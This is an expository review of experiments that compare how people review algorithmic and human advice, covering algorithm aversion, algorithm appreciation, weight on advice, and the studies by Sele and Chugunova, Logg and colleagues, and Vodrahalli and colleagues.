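# Human Review of Algorithmic and Human Advice: Effects on the Accuracy of Final Decisions

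## The two comparisons and how they are measured

In many decisions, an adviser makes a recommendation and a decision maker accepts, changes or rejects it. For example, an American judge may see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and a lender may see a model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will default. The adviser can be a person or an algorithm, which in this field means any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast. Researchers have compared the forecasts of people and algorithms since the 1950s, and the algorithms have usually been more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. That result doesn't show whether algorithms keep their advantage when a person reviews the recommendation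 and makes the final decision.

The source difference is the accuracy of final decisions after algorithmic advice minus their accuracy after human advice. The effect of review is the accuracy of the reviewed decision minus the accuracy of the same recommendation left unreviewed. Suppose a driver runs into traffic on the way to work and must decide whether to take a detour, which a navigation app proposes on some mornings and a colleague in the passenger seat proposes on others. The source difference corresponds to how much sooner the driver arrives with the app's advice than with the colleague's. The effect of review corresponds to how much sooner the driver arrives by judging each proposal than by always following it.

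The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a human adviser 70%, and that after review, the final decisions are right 77% of the time with the algorithm's advice and 73% with the human's.

| Adviser | Recommendation left alone | Decision after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 80% | 77% | −3 points |
| Human | 70% | 73% | +3 points |
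| Algorithm minus human | +10 points | +4 points (source difference) | −6 points |

In this table, final decisions are 4 points more accurate with algorithmic advice than with human advice, so an organisation that has to keep a reviewer should choose the algorithm. But review makes the algorithm's recommendations less accurate, while it improves the human adviser's. An organisation that can drop the reviewer would therefore do best to use the algorithm's recommendations unchanged.

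Even a reviewer who behaves normally can make decisions less accurate when reviewing an algorithm's advice and more accurate when reviewing a human's, because a more accurate adviser leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. Suppose that in 100 cases the algorithm is wrong 20 times and the human adviser 30 times. If the reviewer corrects 5 of the algorithm's mistakes but makes 8 of its right answers wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If the same reviewer corrects 9 of the human adviser's mistakes and makes 6 right answers wrong, accuracy rises from 70% to 73%.

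The bottom row of the table holds for any set of figures:

source difference = (algorithm's unreviewed accuracy − human adviser's unreviewed accuracy) + (effect of review on algorithmic advice − effect of review on human advice)

Here the source difference is 10 + (−3 − 3) = 4 points. When both advisers are equally accurate, the first term is zero, and the source difference equals the difference between the two effects of review. If both are right 75% of the time, and review brings the algorithm's recommendations to 74% and the human adviser's to 76%, the source difference is −1 − (+1) = −2 points. If review lowers both to 72%, the source difference is zero, even though accuracy fell by 3 points in each case. An experiment that finds no source difference between equally accurate advisers therefore shows only that review had the same effect on both kinds of advice, which could be an improvement,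 a decline or no change.

It therefore matters a great deal whether an experiment holds the quality of the advice equal. When the advisers are a real algorithm and a real person, the source difference combines the gap in their skill with the way people treat them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that a preference for the doctor in earlier studies comparing an algorithm with a doctor is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much weight a single expert deserves. They instead showed everyone the same number and changed only its label. This isolates the reaction to the source but removes the advantage that an algorithm might bring in practice.

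The percentage of right answers is a suitable measure of accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. Many of the experiments ask for a number instead, and researchers measure how far the answer is from the truth, so a lower score is better. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), for instance, review slightly lowered accuracy: the average error was 18.0 percentiles with review and 17.4 for recommendations that nobody could change.

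### Two standard designs

The older design, the judge-advisor system, dates from 1995 and is named for its two roles (the "judge" is the decision maker, not a court judge). The decision maker gives an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then estimates again. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph (the true weight was 164 pounds). They then read that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those whose final answer was accurate could enter a raffle for a $10 bonus. Both descriptions of the advice were truthful, since the number was an average of 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

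This design records a person's estimate before they receive any advice, so the researcher can measure how far the advice moved them. Its drawback is that people outside the laboratory often look at the recommendation first.

In the other design, the recommendation is already in the answer box, and the decision maker either submits it or overwrites it. Researchers measure how often people adjust it and by how much. Some systems in use work much like this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. The official sees the system's assessment and then validates or modifies it, without stating a judgement of their own. The concern in the paper is that the assessment then acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. An unchanged recommendation is also hard to interpret, because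 the official may have thought about the case and agreed, or may not have thought about it at all.

Researchers can measure the effect of review with either design if they know the correct answers and score both the recommendation and the final answer. Either design also lets them measure the source difference if some decisions follow algorithmic advice and others follow human advice.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested both designs in one 2019 experiment. Their participants, 1,156 in a pretrial setting and 732 in a lending setting, read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that each borrower would default. One group worked without help. A second gave an estimate, saw a statistical risk assessment and estimated again. A third started with the assessment's figure already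 filled in and could change it. The estimate-first version was the most accurate of all the versions they tried, in both settings. The participants were online workers, so the ranking may not hold for judges or loan officers. But the order of steps can affect accuracy by itself, so a difference between algorithmic and human advice can safely be attributed to the source only when both were presented in the same way.

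Green and Chen also used a scale that adds a third comparison, with people who get no advice. On this scale, 0 is the accuracy of the unaided group and 1 is the accuracy of the risk assessment alone. A group that scores 0.6 is more accurate than people without the assessment but less accurate than the assessment alone. Studies that report only the improvement over unaided people can make review look like a success. Green and Chen's experiment had no human adviser, so it doesn't provide a source difference.

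### How much people use advice

In the judge-advisor system the usual measure of reliance is the weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 150 has moved 10 of a possible 23 pounds, so their weight on the advice is 0.43. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

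The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close. Green and Chen used a similar measure and dropped every case in which the gap was under 5 percentage points. Some people overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives weights above 1 or below 0. Researchers commonly reset these weights to 1 or 0, respectively. Raising negative weights to 0 slightly increases the average.

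*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be lower still, because there were signs that studies with small weights had gone unpublished. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because the errors in two independent estimates of similar quality tend to offset each other, which normally makes the midpoint more accurate. Advice from someone who knows more than the decision maker deserves a weight above 0.5. People on average give advice less than 0.5, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

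The weight people gave to advice depended most on how the experimenters described the adviser. It was 0.32 when the description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. It is less clear whether people also respond to the actual quality of advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that accuracy had no independent influence, but they left it out of the analysis that tested the factors together because they could code it for only 35% of the effect sizes. When considered alone, accuracy did predict the weight. The kind of question also mattered. With a neutrally described adviser, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain matters and 35% on questions with a definite answer. It is therefore not very informative to compare a weight on algorithmic advice from a study of song charts with a weight on human advice from a study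 of city distances.

The general discount on advice also makes a low weight on algorithmic advice hard to interpret. If people move 35% of the way towards an excellent forecast from a statistical model, they may distrust models, or they may overrate their own first guess and would have moved no further for a person. Logg and colleagues raise this problem with studies that ask people to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. It is the reason for including a comparison group that gets its advice from another person.

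### Three names for the ways people respond

Algorithm aversion means using advice less because it comes from an algorithm. The term goes back to Dietvorst and colleagues, who illustrate it with a driver like the one above. They suggest that a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late thinks little of it, but that many people are reluctant to trust a GPS device again after it makes the same mistake. They tested the idea in experiments with forecasts. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school, and some of them saw how well a statistical model predicted students' success. All of them then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did.

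Logg and colleagues dispute the claim, often made by later writers, that this finding proves people dislike algorithms in general. They argue that it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, and point out that participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human alternative. Participants also had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, so the result is more relevant to delegation (submitting a recommendation with no chance to change it) than to review.

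Algorithm appreciation, a term coined by Logg and colleagues, is the reverse tendency, using advice more because it comes from an algorithm. Automation bias means following automated advice too closely, including when it is wrong. Unlike appreciation, it can only be identified against a standard of correct use. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.5 and a human adviser's 0.3 shows appreciation, but is still using the algorithm too little if it is nearly perfect.

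None of this measures accuracy, because how much a given weight helps or hurts depends on where the first estimate and the advice lie in relation to the right answer. The guesser who moved from 140 to 150 pounds, a weight of 0.43, cut the error from 24 pounds to 14 because the true weight was 164. Had the true weight been 135, the same move would have raised the error from 5 pounds to 15. Someone who first says 162 and ignores the advice has a weight of 0 but ends up only 2 pounds from the true weight of 164.

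Acceptance rates have the same limitation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that officials who use RisCanvi agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, so fewer than one in five of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do. These figures may well reflect over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, but they do not establish it, because the 96.8% covers all assessments and the 18% only the positive ones. A tool can be poor at identifying the few who reoffend and still be right about most of those who do not. Measuring how the officials' agreement affected accuracy would require knowing which assessments they accepted, which they changed and how each case turned out.

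## A test with correctable forecasts from a model or a person

Sele and Chugunova measured the effects of both the advice's source and human review in an online experiment with 292 people in autumn 2021. The participants predicted how well American high-school students had done in a national maths test. For each student, they got a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Only some participants could change the recommendation before submitting it. The model's and the person's recommendations were almost identical, so the experiment mainly tests how people use advice from each source.

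The predictions were percentile ranks. A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of test takers, and someone who predicts 60 for that student is off by 10 percentiles.

### How the experiment worked

Participants saw nine facts about each student, including the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and the job the student hoped to have at 30. The students and their scores were real. The task and the model come from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). The model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Someone who answered 50 for every student would be off by about 25 on average if the students' ranks were evenly spread, so the model was useful but far from exact.

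Sele and Chugunova first had 200 Americans do the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For the human recommendations, they picked estimates from this group that were within 2 percentiles of the model's. They told participants in the main experiment that both advisers were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but not that the two recommendations for each student were nearly the same.

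Participants made predictions about the same 20 students in the same order, in four blocks of five, and chose an adviser before each block. They were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the delegation group (108 people), the adviser's recommendation automatically became the participant's prediction. In the review group (184 people), the recommendation was already in the answer box, and participants could submit it or replace it with any other number.

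People in the review group got the adviser they had chosen only 60% of the time, and they knew this in advance. If everyone had got their choice, people who like algorithms would have reviewed most of the algorithmic recommendations, and a difference between the advisers might have come from differences between the reviewers. Because some choices were overridden, 91.3% of the review group saw both kinds of recommendation, so Sele and Chugunova could compare how the same person handled each. They found no reliable sign that people were better at reviewing recommendations from the adviser they preferred.

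Each participant's bonus depended on one of their 20 predictions, picked at random. The bonus was 15 Swiss francs if the prediction was within 5 percentiles of the truth, 3 francs less for every further 5 percentiles, and nothing beyond 25. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy while they worked. Sele and Chugunova withheld feedback because in many real applications nobody knows right away whether a recommendation was correct. Participants therefore never saw the model make a mistake, whereas in the original research on algorithm aversion, people avoided the model after seeing it make mistakes.

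### Choice and confidence

In the delegation group, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although they knew that both advisers were equally accurate on average. The share was 7 percentage points higher in the review group (p = 0.01), largely because more participants there chose the algorithm in every block. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can correct it.

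Dietvorst and colleagues had found a similar effect when people chose between an adviser's forecasts and their own. When people had to use a model's forecasts unchanged, 46% chose them, compared with 69% when they could change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles. The share choosing another person's forecasts rose by about as much, from 21% to 41%. Being able to change the forecasts therefore seems to make any adviser more attractive, and it isn't obvious why it should lead people to favour an algorithm over another person.

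People in the review group were also more confident in the predictions they submitted than people in the delegation group, although their predictions were slightly worse. On average, they rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, while the delegation group rated theirs at 41.

### The effect of review

Review raised the average error by about 3%, from 17.4 percentiles in the delegation group to 18.0 (p = 0.04).

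The reviewers adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so this result was not due to their simply accepting the advice. The average adjustment was 6.9 percentiles counting untouched recommendations as zero, or about 11 percentiles per changed recommendation. Since only those changes could affect accuracy, the overall loss of 0.6 percentiles amounts to about 1 percentile per adjustment. A change of 11 percentiles can move a prediction as much as 11 percentiles closer to the truth or further from it, so the harmful adjustments must have only slightly outweighed the helpful ones.

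A p-value of 0.04 isn't strong evidence by itself, but Dietvorst and colleagues had already found the same thing with this task in an experiment with 818 online participants and no human adviser. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. For the first ten students, one group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, one could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and one could change them freely. Free changes made the forecasts significantly less accurate than the model's (p = 0.021). With changes of up to 10 percentiles, the forecasts were about as accurate as the model's.

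For a second round of ten students, participants could choose a method themselves:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People who chose different methods may also have differed in skill, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that people who freely change a model's forecasts are less accurate than the model but much more accurate than people who ignore it.

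Weight on advice can't be calculated from Sele and Chugunova's experiment, because nobody gave an estimate before seeing a recommendation. Another experiment, by Dietvorst and colleagues, suggests how far such recommendations move people. Forecasts made without seeing the model's differed from them by 18.66 percentiles on average, compared with 8.18 when people saw the model's forecasts first and could use them freely. Sele and Chugunova's participants in Zurich probably also ended up much closer to the recommendations than they would have on their own, even though they changed most of the recommendations.

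### The gap between the two advisers

In the review group, final predictions were off by 18.3 percentiles after algorithmic advice and 17.7 after human advice. This difference of 0.6 percentiles, the same size as the effect of review, was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

Participants adjusted recommendations from the two advisers equally often. When they made a change, they moved the algorithm's figure by 10.5 percentiles on average and the other person's by 11.4. (In a later blog post, Sele and Chugunova write that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations, but their paper shows a difference only in the size of the changes.)

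Sele and Chugunova interpret the smaller changes as automation bias. The smaller changes do show that people followed the algorithm a little more closely than the person, which is algorithm appreciation. But in this experiment the changes made predictions worse on average, so participants would have done better to follow both advisers more closely. It's therefore hard to say that they followed the algorithm too closely.

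The paper also suggests that people may find it particularly difficult to correct an algorithm. Its evidence is that the recommendations were almost identical, but people made larger changes to the human ones and their final predictions were more accurate after human advice. This combination is odd because, if changes are harmful on average, smaller changes to the algorithm's recommendations should have protected their accuracy. The paper's explanation can be right only if people made better changes to the human adviser's figures than to the algorithm's.

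One of the paper's regressions makes it possible to look at this more closely. It estimates the error of the final prediction from the adviser and from whether the participant made a change. The starting figure is 18.61 percentiles, for an algorithmic recommendation that the participant left alone. The estimate is 0.616 lower if the participant changed the recommendation and 0.761 lower if it came from a person. If both are true, both reductions apply, but 0.437 has to be added back. This gives four average errors:

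| Adviser | Recommendation left alone | Recommendation adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 18.61 | 17.99 |
| Another person | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The gap between the advisers is more than twice as large among the recommendations that people left alone as among those they changed. One would expect the opposite if bad changes to the algorithm's figures had caused the gap. The untouched recommendations made up only 37% of the total, but they account for more than half of the overall gap (0.37 × 0.76 = 0.28, compared with 0.63 × 0.32 = 0.20 for the adjusted ones). When someone leaves a recommendation alone, the final prediction is the adviser's own figure, so its error can't be the result of a bad correction.

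The gap among untouched recommendations might mean that the two sets of advice differed slightly in accuracy, since they could differ by up to 2 percentiles for each student. People also chose their adviser block by block, so one adviser may have supplied more of the recommendations for students who were hard to predict. In either case, part of the gap would not be due to how people reviewed the advice.

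It's also possible that the advice was equally accurate overall, but that people left more of the bad recommendations unchanged when they came from the algorithm. This would support the paper's suggestion. The algorithmic recommendations that people changed would then have been more accurate to begin with, so the changes would have added more error than the table shows. If the average error before review was 17.4 percentiles for both advisers, each change to an algorithmic recommendation added about 1.3 percentiles of error, and each change to a human one about 0.5.

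The regression can't show which explanation is right, because it includes the error of the final prediction but not the error of the recommendation before the participant saw it. The estimates are also so imprecise (0.761 with a standard error of 0.700, and 0.437 with a standard error of 0.857) that chance could easily have produced the whole pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are worse at correcting algorithms than at correcting other people.

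The adjusted predictions have lower errors than the untouched ones in both rows of the table, probably because the recommendations people chose to change were closer to the truth from the start. The adjustments themselves don't seem to have improved accuracy, since the people in the delegation group, who couldn't adjust anything, had the lowest average error of all. If the average recommendation was off by 17.4 percentiles and the untouched ones by about 18.3, the ones that people changed must have been off by about 16.9 beforehand. After the changes they were off by about 17.8.

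### Errors visible only in hindsight

Sele and Chugunova were most concerned about the recommendations furthest from the truth. They called an error large if the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true rank, which was the case for the worst quarter. Participants adjusted 60% of these recommendations and 64% of the others (p = 0.02). When they made a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. The pattern was the same for both advisers and held when Sele and Chugunova used the exact size of the error instead of a cut-off. They conclude that reviewers fail to act as an "emergency brake". They had already written in the 2022 working paper that the result raises concerns about people's ability to monitor recommendations.

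Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) adopt this reading in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, presenting the result as a case where decisions can get worse because human oversight is "mechanical rather than discretionary". That description doesn't fit the participants well, because they changed 63% of the recommendations they saw.

A more basic difficulty is that the paper sorted the errors by the students' true ranks, which the participants didn't know. Suppose two students have exactly the same profile, and the model recommends 60 for both. One turns out to be at the 62nd percentile and the other at the 90th. The first recommendation has a small error and the second a large one, but no reviewer could have told them apart. Leaving the second recommendation alone was therefore as sensible as leaving the first.

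*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes this objection with two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Many studies count it as correct to accept advice that proves right and reject advice that proves wrong. Fok calls this outcome-graded reliance. It would require the lender to accept the algorithm's advice on one application and reject the same advice on the other. The alternative, strategy-graded reliance, depends on whether the adviser could be expected to do better than the decision maker, given what was known at the time.

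By that standard, participants in the maths task should have accepted most of the recommendations. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, while people who relied on their own forecasts in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues were off by 24.5. Unless something in the profile pointed to a mistake, accepting the recommendation was the best choice, even in many cases that later counted as large errors.

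The direction of a change also matters. Suppose someone changes every recommendation by 10 percentiles, with no idea whether it is too high or too low. A recommendation that was off by 30 is then off by either 20 or 40, an average of 30. A recommendation that was off by only 4 is then off by either 6 or 14, an average of 10. Random changes thus do no harm on average when the error is large, but a lot of harm when it is small. So participants wouldn't have become more accurate just by changing the worst recommendations more often, because they would also have needed some clue about the direction of the error.

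Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that grading by outcomes can even make people seem to rely on an algorithm too much when they rely on it too little. They measure reliance as the share of cases in which a person follows the algorithm, among those where the person would otherwise have answered differently. Suppose the algorithm is right in 70 of 100 such cases and the person in the other 30, with no way to tell which are which. Someone who always follows the algorithm gets 70 right. Someone who follows it in a random 60 cases can expect to get 54 right (42 by following it and 12 by not).

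The second person would do better by following the algorithm more, but they also accept 18 wrong recommendations, which a researcher who grades by outcomes would count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues attribute the 16 lost answers to the person's level of reliance. They distinguish this from the loss caused by failing to use available information that is sufficient to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

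Sele and Chugunova's two main findings about accuracy seem to point to opposite mistakes. The comparison with the delegation group suggests that people changed the recommendations too much, while the result for large errors seems to suggest that they changed some too little. We can't tell from the experiment how much accuracy was lost to each mistake, because that requires knowing what each person would have answered without the recommendation.

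The objection doesn't explain why people changed recommendations with large errors less often than the others. If the errors had been unrelated to anything participants could see, people should have changed both kinds equally often, so something visible must have been related to the errors. It could have been the recommendation itself, since people were less likely to adjust very low or very high figures. If those figures had more large errors, this habit could produce the pattern. Some students may also have looked typical but done unusually well or badly in the test. Their profiles would then have misled the model and the reviewer in the same way, and the reviewer would have seen no reason to disagree.

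Every participant also saw the same 20 students, so the worst quarter of the recommendations concerned only about five of them, and the difference between 60% and 64% depends heavily on how people reacted to those few profiles. The statistical tests account for differences between participants, but a different set of students might have given a different result.

The reviewers were still not a good safeguard, because they did not catch the largest errors. But the result doesn't show that they were careless. An experiment can show that only if it includes mistakes that an attentive reviewer could have noticed, as in studies where the researchers plant them.

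### How far the findings apply elsewhere

The participants were 24 years old on average, and most studied at ETH Zurich, a technical university. They didn't need to know anything about American schools. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might make better adjustments, but they aren't convinced experts would be more accurate overall, because in earlier research experts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did. If experts had also relied less on the advice here, they would have changed the recommendations more and might have lost more accuracy as a result.

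The participants also had exactly the same information as the model. Dietvorst and colleagues expect that review could do more harm when an algorithm uses far more information than a person can take in. They note that even large adjustments may improve accuracy when the reviewer has important information that the algorithm lacks.

Because the two advisers were equally accurate, choosing the algorithm more often brought no benefit. Where the algorithm is the better forecaster, as it usually is, review could improve the average decision by making people more willing to use it. Suppose the human adviser had been off by 24.5 percentiles on average, like the people who relied on their own forecasts in the earlier experiment, and the model by 17.5. Moving 7 out of every 100 choices from the person to the model would reduce the average error by about 0.5 percentiles. If review still added 0.6 percentiles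 of error whichever adviser people used, this reduction would offset most of it.

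## Identical advice labelled as algorithmic or human: the general public

Sele and Chugunova's two advisers gave almost the same recommendations, but the small differences between them may have affected the results. Other researchers have ruled this out by giving everyone exactly the same advice and changing only the label, as Logg and colleagues did in their weight-guessing experiment. If participants are randomly assigned to a label, any difference between the two groups comes from either the label or chance.

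Because the advice is equally accurate under both labels, the label can affect final decisions only by changing how often people follow the advice, how far they move towards it, or how well they notice when it is wrong.

Even when the advice is identical, people infer something about its quality from the label. Someone told that a figure came from "an algorithm" may imagine a carefully tested model or a crude formula. The human label matters just as much. Some experimenters attribute the advice to one other participant and others to the average of thousands of people, and it makes sense to give the average more weight. Each experiment therefore measures how people react to one particular pair of descriptions.

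Both labels that Logg and colleagues used were truthful, but other experiments involve some deception. Bogert's *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (2021) reprints the note participants read afterwards, which explained that only the label had differed and let them withdraw their data.

### Weight on advice in three everyday tasks

Logg and colleagues compared the two labels in three tasks, and people gave the advice more weight each time when they thought it came from an algorithm:

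| Task | Participants | Weight on advice, algorithm label | Weight on advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the song task, participants saw a graph of each song's earlier positions on the Billboard Hot 100 and forecast its next one. In the dating task, they read a description of Julia or Mike, looked at a photograph of another person and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person, and how much they would enjoy a dinner together. The advice was the average forecast of earlier participants, 275 for the songs and 48 for the dates. The human label gave these numbers, but the algorithm label did not include any explanation of how the algorithm worked.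 Even so, participants gave less weight to the song advice when it was attributed to 275 people than when it was attributed to an algorithm.

Only the photograph task shows clearly how the label affected accuracy. The advice of 163 pounds was only 1 pound too low, so moving towards it almost always meant moving towards the truth. Closing 45% of the distance to the advice, as with the algorithm label, leaves about 55% of the original error, while closing 30%, as with the human label, leaves about 70%. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would end up about 14 pounds off with the algorithm label and 17 pounds off with the human one. Adopting the advice in full would have left them 1 pound off.

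The gain in accuracy therefore came from the experiment's design. For the songs, Logg and colleagues report how much people used the advice but not how accurate their final forecasts were. An average of 275 forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's, so relying more on it probably helped. The dating forecasts had no right answer, because the descriptions of Julia and Mike were the same except for the pronouns.

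The algorithm label also raised people's confidence more than the human label did. In the photograph task, participants estimated the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. The average estimate rose from 71% to 80% after advice labelled as algorithmic, and from 71% to 75% after advice labelled as human.

Other researchers did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for researchers on judgement and decision making, and paid them bonuses for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it about 0.1 less.

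### Choosing between the two sources

Logg and colleagues repeated the photograph task with 154 people at an American university to test whether people react differently when they see both sources side by side. Those who saw only one source again gave the advice more weight when it came from an algorithm (0.50, compared with 0.35). A further group of 52 chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm. The human adviser was now a single person rather than a crowd, which makes the preference easier to justify.

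Another experiment, with 403 people, examined the role of confidence in one's own judgement. The task was to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

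The 88% is hard to compare with the other results, because participants had not seen any advice and the two sources were described very differently. Participants read that the algorithm was a sophisticated model developed by experienced transportation analysts, but read no such praise of the other participant. The drop from 88% to 66% is more informative, because the algorithm was described the same way in both groups. Participants had about the same confidence in the algorithm whichever alternative they faced, but more confidence in their own estimate than in another participant's. This supports Logg and colleagues' concern that choosing oneself over an algorithm may reflect self-confidence rather than distrust of algorithms.

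### Accuracy in four yes-or-no tasks

To see how a label affects accuracy, researchers need advice that is sometimes wrong and questions with known answers. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, had both. Their American participants, between 94 and 147 for each task, answered 32 questions of one kind:

- which of two periods a painting came from
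- which of two American cities a photograph showed
- whether a comment on the discussion site Reddit was sarcastic
- whether a person in census data earned at least $50,000 a year

Participants answered by moving a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other, which recorded their answer and their confidence. They then saw the advice on the same scale, next to a small icon of a person or a computer, and could move the slider again. The advice was the average response of about 50 earlier participants. In half the cases, chosen at random, the researchers shifted it by a fifth of the slider's width, towards the right answer or away from it. Everyone read that the source was 80% accurate, and its actual accuracy ranged from 73% to 81%, depending on the task. Nobody got feedback on individual questions.

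Before the advice, participants were right 66% to 73% of the time. The advice improved accuracy under both labels:

| Task | Gain, human label | Gain, AI label | Difference | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | +4.7 | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 3.7 points | 6.2 points | +2.5 | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 0.0 | 39.8% | 34.0% |
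| Census | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | +1.1 | 41.8% | 47.5% |

Accuracy was higher with the AI label in three tasks and equal in the fourth, with an average difference of 2 points. Vodrahalli and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences, as they tested only how often and how far people changed their answers. With about 50 to 75 people reading each label in a task, a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance.

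The AI label increased accuracy more in tasks where the advice was much better than participants' own first answers. The advice was about 11 points more accurate than those answers in the art task, 8 points in the cities task and 3 points in the census task. The AI label raised the share of changed answers by about 6 points in each task, but the extra gain in accuracy was 4.7 points in the art task, 2.5 in the cities task and 1.1 in the census task.

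### Whether people use advice and how far they move

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain their results with a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move their answer (integration). They counted an answer as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its width after the advice. The label changed how often this happened in all four tasks. Among the answers that people changed, the weight on advice did not differ significantly between the labels.

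They also asked participants whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task. On average, participants favoured the AI for art, cities and census data, and the average person for sarcasm. They were also more likely to use advice from the source they favoured. In a regression covering all four tasks, rating the source of the advice one standard deviation more favourably raised the odds of using the advice by about 28%, but had no detectable effect on how far those who used it moved their answers towards it. Once the regression included these ratings, the AI label had no clear effect of its own. This suggests that people use advice more when they think its source is good at the task, rather than having a fixed attitude to algorithms.

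Most participants answered the question about their beliefs only after finishing the task, so their experience of the advice could have influenced their answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore asked a smaller group both before and after the task, and found no systematic change.

The role of beliefs was less consistent in their follow-up experiments. The result held for participants in the UK, but the estimate for participants in Asia was less than half the American one and could have been due to chance. When the researchers repeated the art task after telling people that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate, beliefs had no clear effect in either version, and at 95% the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

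The model also explains only part of the differences in accuracy. If people treat advice the same way once they have decided to use it, the gain in accuracy should be roughly proportional to the number of answers they change. In the art task, people changed their answers 1.14 times as often when the advice was labelled as AI, so the gain should have risen from 7.1 points to about 8.1, but it rose to 11.8. The same calculation predicts a gain of 4.2 points for cities, where the observed gain was 6.2, and 2.7 points for the census data, where it was 3.5.

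The extra changes may have come on questions where the advice was especially useful. People may also have changed their answers by more when the advice was labelled as AI. A regression for the art task alone suggests this, but the effect did not reappear in the versions with 65% and 95% accuracy. The rest of the difference may be due to chance.

In the sarcasm task, people changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled human, but their final answers were no more accurate than with the AI label. This may be because the expected difference was too small to show up reliably in a group of 97 people. Based on the number of changed answers, accuracy should have risen by about 2.8 points with the AI label and 3.3 with the human one. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest instead that wrong advice cancelled out the benefit, because the sarcasm task had more questions with incorrect advice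 than the others. By their own figures, however, the advice in the sarcasm task was right 78.9% of the time, more often than in the art or census task.

### Harder questions and wrong advice

People may rely on algorithms more when a question is hard. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, which reports three experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. The easy photographs were enlarged corners of the hard ones. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

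In the first experiment, each participant saw only one of the labels. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.11 for easy photographs and by about 0.14 for hard ones. Because the advice was always the correct number, the added weight was almost certain to improve accuracy, as in the photograph task with the 163-pound advice. If someone guesses 1,000 for a crowd of 2,000, for example, 0.14 more weight on the advice brings their final estimate 140 people closer to the truth.

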